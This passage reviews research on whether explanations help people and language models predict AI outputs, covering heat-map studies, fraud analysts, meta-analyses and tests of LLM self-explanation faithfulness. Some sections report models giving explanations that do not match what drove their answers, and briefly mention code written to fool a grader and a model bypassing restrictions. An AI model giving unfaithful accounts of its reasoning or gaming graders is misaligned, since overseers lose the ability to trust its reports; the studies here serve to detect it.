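The researchers then added explanations of misclassified homes and of counterfactual examples, all close to the boundary between classes. Correct predictions rose to 31 with LIME and 23 with SHAP. This suggests that the choice of examples matters, perhaps because cases near a boundary show where the output changes. But participants were predicting the same two homes again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The study also had no group without explanations, so its results don't show how much either method helped.

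### Heat maps and what they leave out

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three image tasks, and analysed results from about 240 per task. In Hase and Bansal's study, the same people had made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Colin and colleagues were concerned that practice could distort such results, so they assigned each participant to a single condition. Six groups each saw heat maps from a different attribution method, and one saw no explanations. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the model. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images and predicted the model's outputs for seven new ones.

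In one task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, participants without explanations predicted 63 per cent of its outputs correctly. Those with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of the image, predicted 84 per cent, a normalised gain of 0.57. In another task, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that most participants could not tell apart. In the last session, participants predicted 79 per cent of its outputs correctly without explanations and 86 per cent with SmoothGrad, the best method in that session. In the remaining task, no method reliably helped participants predict the outputs of a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

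The ranking of the methods also changed, with plain gradient maps among the least useful for the huskies and wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. The control maps made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy, so just having something extra to look at did not help.

Colin and colleagues measured usefulness by dividing people's accuracy at predicting the model's outputs with explanations by their accuracy without them, combined over the three sessions. Grad-CAM scored 1.34 for huskies and wolves, the best methods scored 1.13 for leaves, and none exceeded 1.00 for foxes. The maximum possible ratio is lower for easier tasks. If people predict 79 per cent of outputs correctly without explanations, even perfect predictions with them give a ratio of only 1.27.

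They then checked whether more faithful methods were more useful. They measured faithfulness by how far the network's score fell when they removed the pixels a method ranked as most important. The most faithful methods did not help people more, and some were among the least useful. Low faithfulness also could not explain why every method failed for the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that a heat map shows where the important part of an image is but not what about it matters. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but highlighted ears are less helpful if both kinds of fox have similar ears, because a participant still doesn't know whether the network responds to their shape, size or colour. Across the three tasks, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more alike in the two classes, but three tasks are too few to establish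 that this similarity was the cause.

### How accurate the explanation has to be

The methods in that study differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness, so its results do not show that accuracy is unimportant. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied only accuracy. In this preregistered study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would classify irregular curves. Each curve contained an added peak, which made it class A, or an added valley, which made it class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size made these hard to find, so a heat map highlighted where to look. Participants could see the heat map during the test, but it did not give away the answer because it did not show whether the highlighted feature was a peak or a valley.

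The highlighted region overlapped the correct one by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the classes of 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Average accuracy was 69 per cent with fully correct heat maps, 62.5 per cent with 85 per cent overlap, 54 per cent with 70 per cent overlap and 52.5 per cent with 55 per cent overlap.

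People clearly predicted worse with heat maps that had at most 70 per cent overlap than with fully correct ones. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive, so it is unclear whether small improvements in faithfulness matter. Baer and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they could not tell whether the least accurate maps were merely uninformative or drew attention away from the right place.

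Even fully correct heat maps helped only some participants. Of the 51 people who received them, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the classes correctly, while many others remained near chance. When the researchers asked the 23 what the AI had used to classify, 12 described the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without understanding the rule, or been unable to put the rule into words.

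About half of the most successful predictors could not name the cause when asked, which is evidence against the assumption that people who can predict a model's outputs understand why it produces them. Participants' own sense of understanding was no more reliable. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, 40 and 37 per cent respectively agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were barely better than chance.

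Human studies are difficult to run at a large scale, and Poché and colleagues note that recent work often replaces the participants with language models.

### Fraud analysts at work

Baer and colleagues accept that success at forward simulation doesn't necessarily carry over to joint decisions by people and AI. But they call it a minimal requirement, and think an explanation that can't help people predict a model's output in a simple test is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

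Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, directly tested the decisions of three professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions from a large online retailer. A model gives each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most transactions below 500 and declines those above 617. Analysts review those in between and can approve them, decline them, or pass them to a more senior colleague.

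The researchers compared seven conditions, each with 500 transactions. Analysts saw the transaction data alone, the data with the model's score, or the data and score with one of five kinds of explanation. Three were real explanations, produced by LIME, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter. The last two methods calculate attributions for models made of decision trees. Of the other two kinds of explanation, one cited random features and the other cited irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

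The condition with the score but no explanation was essential. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of anaesthetists for lacking such a condition. In that study, doctors did better with explained warnings than with no AI, but they might have done just as well with unexplained warnings.

Amarasinghe and colleagues judged decisions by their cost to the retailer. They estimated that blocking a legitimate purchase costs 0.8 times its value. Half of these customers will not complete the purchase by another method, and one in ten will take away future business worth three times its value. They put the cost of approving a fraudulent purchase at three times its value. With these figures,

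dollar regret = (0.8 × blocked legitimate purchases + 3 × approved frauds) / (4 × all legitimate purchases)

where each term is a total value in dollars. The result is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions.

| What the analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
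| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not appreciably reduce dollar regret. None of the real explanations significantly improved decisions beyond what the score achieved. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts by about 16 and 14 seconds, yet analysts were more often sure of their decisions when they saw real explanations.

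Decisions with LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest dollar regret. The differences from the score alone were not statistically significant, but they show how accuracy and regret can rise together. With LIME, analysts blocked 8 per cent of legitimate purchases, compared with 12 per cent with the score alone, but caught only 39 per cent of frauds, compared with 49 per cent. A missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked legitimate purchase of the same value.

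In an earlier experiment with the same analysts and retailer, Jesus and colleagues (2021) attributed an increase in accuracy to explanations. But half of the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in reality, and the measure of success ignored the transactions' value. The later study is more realistic, but it had only about 75 frauds in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. TreeSHAP was also the first kind of explanation the analysts saw, and they may have been slow partly because they were not used to explanations.

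### Why better predictions may not produce better decisions

Someone who makes a decision with an AI system can usually see its output and so does not have to predict it. What matters is knowing when to overrule it. For a yes/no decision,

accuracy of the decisions = model's accuracy + share of cases in which the person corrects an error − share of cases in which the person overrules a correct output

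Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. A loan officer who can predict all of its outputs but always follows them will also be right in 80. An officer who corrects 12 of the model's errors and wrongly overrules it in 5 cases will be right in 87. An explanation improves decisions only if it increases corrections by more than it increases wrong overrulings.

Sometimes the same knowledge helps a person both predict a model's output and recognise that it is wrong. A participant who learns that a network recognises wolves by the snow can predict its output for a husky in snow and, if they know what a husky looks like, can also see that this output will be wrong. In the housing study, Jalali and colleagues noticed that 15 of the 22 participants with SHAP often identified a home's true price class but failed to predict the network's misclassification.

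An explanation may also give people no new information. Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people received advice from an AI. In one, all three explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because they contained little relevant information that people lacked. Better explanations of that model might make its outputs easier to predict without giving people any new information about the text.

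Explanations can also affect how readily people follow a model. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 per cent of participants who saw only the AI's prediction made more accurate decisions than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations but lower with explanations that a language model had written to be persuasive. This result was exploratory, but one possible reason for it is that persuasive explanations discourage people from correcting the AI when it is wrong.

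Baer and colleagues describe a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified architectural styles with help from an AI. Incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy while they worked with the AI and left them worse at the task when they later did it alone.

Explanations can improve decisions without raising overall accuracy. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compared parole decisions made without AI, with AI, and with AI plus explanations about fairness. Average accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions. But with the explanations, accuracy differed less between groups defined by race and sex, and a larger share of parole denials were correct.

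### Results across many experiments

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers. They analyzed 370 effect sizes, since many experiments contributed several. They measured each effect with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

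Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Providing an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. Whether the people or the AI were better at the task alone mattered more. In one study they discuss, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. On bird images, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

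In most of these experiments, participants never found out whether their decisions had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same 370 effect sizes and found that only ten of the 74 papers had conditions with such feedback. When people received explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, with a 95 per cent credible interval from −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval included zero (−0.18 to 0.48).

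Berger and colleagues propose that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. This is plausible but unproven. Only 24 effect sizes involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment in the collection varied the feedback. If they are right, lending is a difficult case, because a loan officer finds out only after months or years whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

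A more recent analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Unlike in the 2024 analysis, AI help improved people's performance more in studies where the AI gave an explanation. The explanations may not have caused the larger improvement, since those studies may have differed in other ways. AI agents carried out the search and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

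A model may be more useful if its judgements are combined with people's than if its outputs are explained to them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared a method that combines independent human and AI judgements with giving people explained AI advice. The combined judgements were more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons and about equally accurate in two. The three in which they were less accurate all came from a study of deceptive hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51 per cent of the time.

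## Testing explanations of language models

A language model can explain its own answers in words. If a bank used one to assess loan applications, it could ask the model why it refused someone and get a paragraph about income, debt and savings. This self-explanation is easy to read and can describe how several conditions work together, which a list of numbers cannot. But the model generates it like any other text, so it may give good reasons that had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers test self-explanations much as they test explanations on people, except that the predictor is usually another language model. This makes it practical to test thousands of explanations but creates some new problems.

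### The first tests

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced the test that most later work builds on. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would infer that it will also answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it answers "no", the explanation has misled the reader. Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions, and used those whose answers a reader could infer from the explanation to calculate two measures:

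precision = the proportion of these follow-up questions on which the model gives the answer the reader inferred

generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of these follow-up questions

"All birds can fly" has high generality because it applies to questions about many kinds of bird, but it is less precise because it gives the wrong answer for penguins. "Eagles can fly" would be precise but have almost no generality. Chen and colleagues found that even GPT-4's explanations had low precision, and that precision was unrelated to how plausible people found the explanations.

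Precision does not measure whether predictions are better with the explanation than without it. Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tested this in *ALMANACS*, a set of scenarios on twelve safety-related topics, such as ethical reasoning. One language model predicted another's answers using written rationales, counterfactual examples, attention weights or integrated gradients. Averaged over the topics, none of the four types of explanation led to better predictions than no explanation.

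Other researchers planted a hint in the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". When a model followed the hint, they checked whether its explanation reported this. Mayne and colleagues argue that such tests become less informative as models improve, because newer models follow the hints less often. They wanted a test that works with ordinary questions.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

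Six of the seven datasets Mayne and colleagues used are tables about people. The models had to predict, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee was likely to leave, or whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Mayne and colleagues turned each case into a short description in ordinary words.

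In each trial, called a counterfactual simulation, a predictor sees the model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a similar one, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The experiment used 18 models, five predictors and 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset. The table covers six of the models. The normalised gain is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanations removed. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

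| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

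Explanations from all 18 models helped predictors, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent. In the Qwen 3 family the gain grew steadily with model size, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and the highest gain came from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. More reasoning before the answer made little difference. The explanations that the Qwen models wrote for users averaged 135 words and were more useful to predictors than the models' reasoning, which averaged 722 words. The predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant points in the longer text.

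The normalised gain varied widely between subjects. Across all models, it was 43 per cent for diabetes and only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by the Gemma 3 models made the predictors less accurate, with a normalised gain of −30 per cent for Gemma 3 12B.

Mayne and colleagues estimated how many errors were due to randomness in the models' answers by running two models repeatedly and scoring an ideal predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer. Its normalised gain would have been 78 per cent for Qwen 3 32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, so randomness accounts for less than half of what the explanations failed to convey.

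### Explanations that misled every predictor

In one dilemma, the car can continue into a barrier and kill its passengers: two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue. Both explained that four people would die either way, and that the car should not actively turn towards people outside it. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women and changed nothing else, both models chose to swerve and kill the men on the crossing.

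Anyone who believed either explanation would have predicted the opposite. The answers fit a preference for sparing women better than they fit the stated principle. But each model answered each question only once, so the answers can't show how stable that preference is.

For the ten models whose figures the paper reports, all five predictors gave the wrong answer for 6 to 15 per cent of explanations. This is a rough guide to how often explanations mislead, because it includes cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway and excludes explanations that misled only some of them.

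In the income data, these failures were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age changed. This suggests that models mislead people less by hiding prejudice than by failing to describe how they use the features most relevant to the task. Some failures did occur when race changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female executive who had never married earned more than 50,000 dollars, and gave her occupation as the main reason without mentioning race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Because race and marital status both changed, the pair does not show which of them altered the answer.

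### What a model knows about itself

A self-explanation might help a predictor just by pointing out what usually matters in such cases, even if it contains no special knowledge of the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation by a model that came from a different family and had given the same answer.

The predictors did slightly worse when explanations by outside models replaced the self-explanations. Depending on the family, the normalised gain was 30 to 36 per cent with self-explanations and 28 to 33 per cent with outside explanations. The difference was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points and was statistically significant for all five families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasons. However, outside explanations achieved 88 to 95 per cent of the gain from self-explanations, so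 most of the benefit did not depend on which model wrote the explanation.

In some cases, though, it mattered a great deal which model's explanation the predictors read. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her salary and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second question, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's second answer correctly when they read that model's explanation, and incorrectly when they read the other's.

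### Weaker predictors gain more

The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, the predictors in this experiment often expected a change, perhaps because a pair of slightly different cases suggests that the difference matters. They made this mistake in 17 to 39 per cent of such cases without explanations and in 12 to 20 per cent with them. Part of the measured gain therefore came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a change.

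GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two strongest predictors, showed this tendency less strongly. Explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker predictors. Their normalised gains come to about 23 per cent, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the other three. An even stronger predictor might gain even less, or it might get more out of the same explanations.

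*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* found the same pattern with general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 either reasoned step by step before answering or justified their answers afterwards. The step-by-step reasoning was no more useful than the later justifications. It raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, while the justifications raised it by 32. For a stronger predictor, the gains were 15 and 16 points.

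The larger gains need to be read with some caution. On one kind of yes-or-no follow-up question, the weaker predictor was right only 40.5 per cent of the time without explanations, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The study also recorded how often predictors answered, so explanations may have improved the scores partly by leading predictors to answer more often.

The study also asked people to predict GPT-4's answers to seven kinds of follow-up for each of 50 questions, rate their confidence and write down how they reached each prediction. Explanations improved their accuracy too. This supports the automated results, though it comes from a single, older model and short factual questions.

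### Finding unexpected behaviour and its causes

When a model's input is a table of patients or employees, we know in advance which features might matter, but in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, almost anything in the text might affect the response. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system called CHIVE to find surprising behaviour in such conversations and investigate it by experiment.

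One of their examples concerns a piece of computer code that a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain. It contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by its first argument, rounds the result down and adds the second argument. With the arguments 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. CHIVE investigated this in four steps:

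1. It ran Gemma on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 responses to each. In this case, 26 of the 30 contained the mistake.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses, flagged the mistake as unexpected and wrote a yes/no question for recognising it. The system ignores behaviour that occurs in fewer than 30 per cent of responses, because chance affects rare behaviour too much.
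3. An agent proposed possible causes, edited the prompt to test each one and collected 30 new responses every time. Another model applied the same yes/no question to count the mistakes. Renaming the arguments "a" and "b" reduced them to 1 in 30. With "upper" and "lower", they still occurred in 57 per cent of responses. Removing all the surrounding code made almost no difference.
4. A judge model checked whether the experiments supported the explanation, which was that the names "max" and "min" suggested the wrong range. CHIVE kept only explanations with good support.

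An investigation of this kind costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues found many of the resulting explanations compelling, but a language model had written them and might have missed something, so they judged truth by the measured effects of the edits instead. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the cases in between. The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigating agent had selected those edits as worth trying.

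CHIVE also found misleading reasoning in a prompt with no planted hints. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In all 30 responses, it chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and it mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen3-8B chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

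### Reading the model's activations

When a language model processes text, it produces lists of internal numbers called activations. Several tools translate these into words. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of the activations at a chosen point in the text. A sparse autoencoder breaks them down into features, each with a short label. All three have helped investigators discover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model.

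Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the tools also help with behaviour that nobody had planted. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim about an edit, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true. It could also use one of the tools up to five times. The score is the chance that the predictor rates a true claim as more likely than a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For claims about Gemma 3 27B, the predictor scored 0.814 with the conversation alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder.

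None of the tools helped GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and the natural-language autoencoder reduced Gemini's score from 0.793 to 0.654. The tools also didn't help when the claims were about a second model, when there were more tool calls, or after another model had worked overnight to improve the instructions.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question. But the predictor could already see both in the conversation, and it needed evidence of whether the feature caused the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's output stated such a link for only 3 of 479 true claims. It contained weaker hints for 47 per cent of true claims, but also for 30 per cent of false ones, and these hints added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the transcript.

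The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the predictor. One user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming platform Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared only once in the prompt, as a default value in another tool's description, and changing that default stopped the lookup. The predictor identified the default when it had only the transcript, but after also reading the autoencoder's descriptions, which mentioned famous streamers, it concluded that Gemma had chosen a well-known name and that the default did not matter.

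Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, uses tools like these in system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In a summary for the company's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons their result may not apply there. Most behaviours that CHIVE found are simple, such as a coding mistake, whereas system cards discuss more sophisticated ones, such as code written to fool a grader. The model may represent the sophisticated behaviours more distinctly, which would make them easier for the tools to detect. Investigators can also concentrate on unusually specific tool output rather than rely on typical output. Finally, system cards often include claims about what the model believed, but not about what would have changed its behaviour.

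The researchers point out that the last reason is weaker than it looks. Suppose a tool's output suggests that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the restriction had it thought it lacked permission, which is a claim about a counterfactual input. They conclude that the tools can still provide evidence about a model's internal states, but that causal claims based on them are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tools with reading the transcript, so it is hard to tell what the tools added.

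### Training models to explain themselves

Training might improve a model's explanations when they don't help people predict its behavior. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes their answers to changed questions easier to predict. Karvonen and colleagues report that this training improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions. A model can apparently learn to report one kind of influence without getting much better at explaining anything else.

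Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, on tens of thousands of varied claims from CHIVE. Each model was given one of its own conversations and answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour. Both improved substantially on new conversations, including some from a different source, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 given the same text.

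The training also helped with planted hints, although it had included none. In one test, users described a personal dispute and added their own opinion about who was to blame. Before the training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82 per cent of the cases where the verdict did change and 9 per cent of those where it did not. The larger model never predicted a change before the training, and afterwards did so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the verdict changed.

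Answering such questions has little practical value, since anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt. An unprompted explanation of what had influenced the model would be more useful. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write full explanations, the larger model became better at recognising when a hint had affected its answer, but the smaller one did not. On new conversations, the trained explanations made weak predictors more accurate and strong ones less accurate. The models had learned to describe specific causes with confidence, but were often wrong about them.

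Karvonen and colleagues also tested for privileged access, meaning whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about Qwen's behaviour, then swapped the roles. In both cases, the outside model predicted as well as the model predicting itself. Li and colleagues (2026) had found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models, but in the narrower setting of planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. One possibility is that a model first has to learn how it generally behaves, and that varied conversations would require more training data before any inside knowledge showed. So far, some tests have found small advantages from privileged access and others have found none.

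### Predictors that bypass the explanation

All these automated tests assume that the predictor uses the explanation. Poché and colleagues examined this assumption by having language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, which sort film reviews, news stories or short biographies into categories. The predictor is usually given some of the classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. The explanations were attributions, written rationales or lists of concepts.

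In one condition the predictor saw only a description of the task and the names of the categories. On several datasets it still predicted more than 70 per cent of the classifier's outputs. The test contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so

score = ½ × agreement with the correct outputs + ½ × agreement with the incorrect outputs

A predictor that always gave the correct category would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a predictor must match at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. It can apparently do this without any information about the classifier, because the same texts are difficult for both.

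Adding explanations changed few predictions. For biographies of dentists, doctors and surgeons, one method described the concept behind "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor", while another used "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". The second description is better, but both methods averaged 0.712 on these biographies. Telling the predictor to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

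Poché and colleagues suspect that predictors mostly solve the task themselves, but they do not claim to have shown that predictors ignore explanations altogether. Explanations produced small gains with three of the four predictors, most clearly on difficult tasks such as distinguishing anger from annoyance.

If the category names are hidden, so that "surgeon" becomes "Class_0", the predictor can't simply recognise a surgeon's biography and give the right label. But an explanation can reveal what the hidden names stand for. Poché and colleagues tried an empty explanation that only names the predicted category. It revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon", so the predictor could again solve the task itself. This explanation scored higher than every real concept-based method. Replacing the names in the explanations would not be enough, because words such as "operation" and "scalpel" give away the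 category just as well.

These problems do not affect all automated tests equally. In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the predictor saw the question, the answer and the possible labels both with and without explanations, so the explanations had no hidden labels to reveal. The predictor's own knowledge of medicine or salaries also helped it in both conditions, so that knowledge could shrink the gain from explanations but not create one. Solving the task was also a poor way to predict the models' answers, since GPT-5.2 was right in only about two-thirds of the cases with a known answer and Gemma 3 27B in about half. A test that reports only accuracy with explanations lacks this comparison, so leaked labels and prior knowledge can inflate its results.

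Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases in which the model is wrong, using several predictors, and always comparing real explanations with an empty one that leaks the labels. If the empty explanation scores best, the ranking of the real ones means little.

### How the choice of cases moves the score

The same explanation can appear to help or harm the same predictor, depending on which cases researchers test. Suppose a predictor without an explanation always expects the model to repeat its first answer. With the explanation, it is right in 80 per cent of the cases where the answer changes and 80 per cent of those where it stays the same. If the answer changes in half of the test cases, the explanation raises accuracy from 50 to 80 per cent. If the answer changes in only one case in ten, the explanation lowers accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent.

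Distance also matters here, as it did for the loan model. Mayne and colleagues let the second question differ from the first in up to one, three or five features, and the gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as this limit rose.

The ranking can also depend on how the question is changed. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* compared follow-up questions that replaced a key term, changed a quantity such as "all" to "some", denied an assumption or added background facts. In four of six settings, explanations helped the weaker predictor most when a term was replaced. For the stronger predictor, the gains from explanations were among the most reliable when a quantity was changed. Added facts alone helped the stronger predictor so much that explanations could add little.

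Mayne and colleagues preferred real cases to artificial ones. To show why, they applied an earlier method, which changes one concept at a time, to the breast cancer data. It produced an impossible case, a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A wrong prediction about such a patient would show little about the explanation. But researchers can use real cases only where somebody has already collected a suitable table of data.

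These choices help to reconcile the positive results with the negative ones. The result for activation tools concerns a different kind of explanation, so it doesn't contradict the findings on self-explanations. The CHIVE experiments conflict with those findings more directly, because they also tested ordinary self-explanations, from models without special training, and these gave no benefit. Both projects used Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had a normalised gain of 29 per cent in the tests by Mayne and colleagues, but gave no benefit in those by Karvonen and colleagues.

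Karvonen and colleagues tried five predictors, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and none benefited, so predictor strength can't be the whole reason. Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering only in the first project, which may have mattered. But the larger Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in this way, had some of the highest gains there.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks. One project used classifications of short, orderly descriptions, and the other selected strange behaviour and mistakes from long conversations. A model that classifies a patient can explain its classification by naming features in the description, and the next question changes one or two of them. To explain its mistake about randomNum, Gemma would have had to identify two misleading names as the cause, and if it could do that, it would probably not have made the mistake.

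## How scale and stakes change what is needed

Researchers who test explanations usually report how many more predictions people or models get right when they have the explanations. A gain of eight percentage points could help someone who handles thousands of similar applications a lot, but barely help someone who wants to understand a single refusal. To compare the gain's value in these two cases, we need to know what people do with their predictions and how much harm their mistakes cause.

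### The value of an explanation for a decision

Guo and colleagues measure an explanation's value by how much it improves a specified decision. Specifying a decision means listing the possible actions, the possible states of the world, how likely each state is beforehand, and a score for every combination of action and state. The decision-maker doesn't know the true state but has some information about it.

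The main example is a doctor deciding whether a patient should have a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. Not doing a biopsy scores ε, a fixed number between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected score of p, so the doctor should order one when p is greater than ε.

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and that 30 per cent of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else should never order a biopsy, and will score 0.5. Now suppose that 40 per cent of patients have a shadow on their X-ray, and that 60 per cent of these patients have the disease, compared with 10 per cent of the others. A doctor who orders biopsies only for patients with a shadow will score, on average,

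0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.54

For this decision, the X-ray is therefore worth 0.04 per patient to a doctor who uses it perfectly. In general, the value of information X is R(X) − R₀, where R(X) and R₀ are the best average scores anyone could achieve with and without X, respectively.

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has the model's input X and its output Y. If Z is the explanation, then

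R(X, Y, Z) = R(X, Y)

The proof works because a program calculates the explanation from the input and the output, so the explanation can't add any information about the patient. The ideal reasoner doesn't need the output either, because the model calculated it from the input. If a heat map highlights the shadow, the ideal reasoner has already seen the shadow and knows exactly how often it indicates disease.

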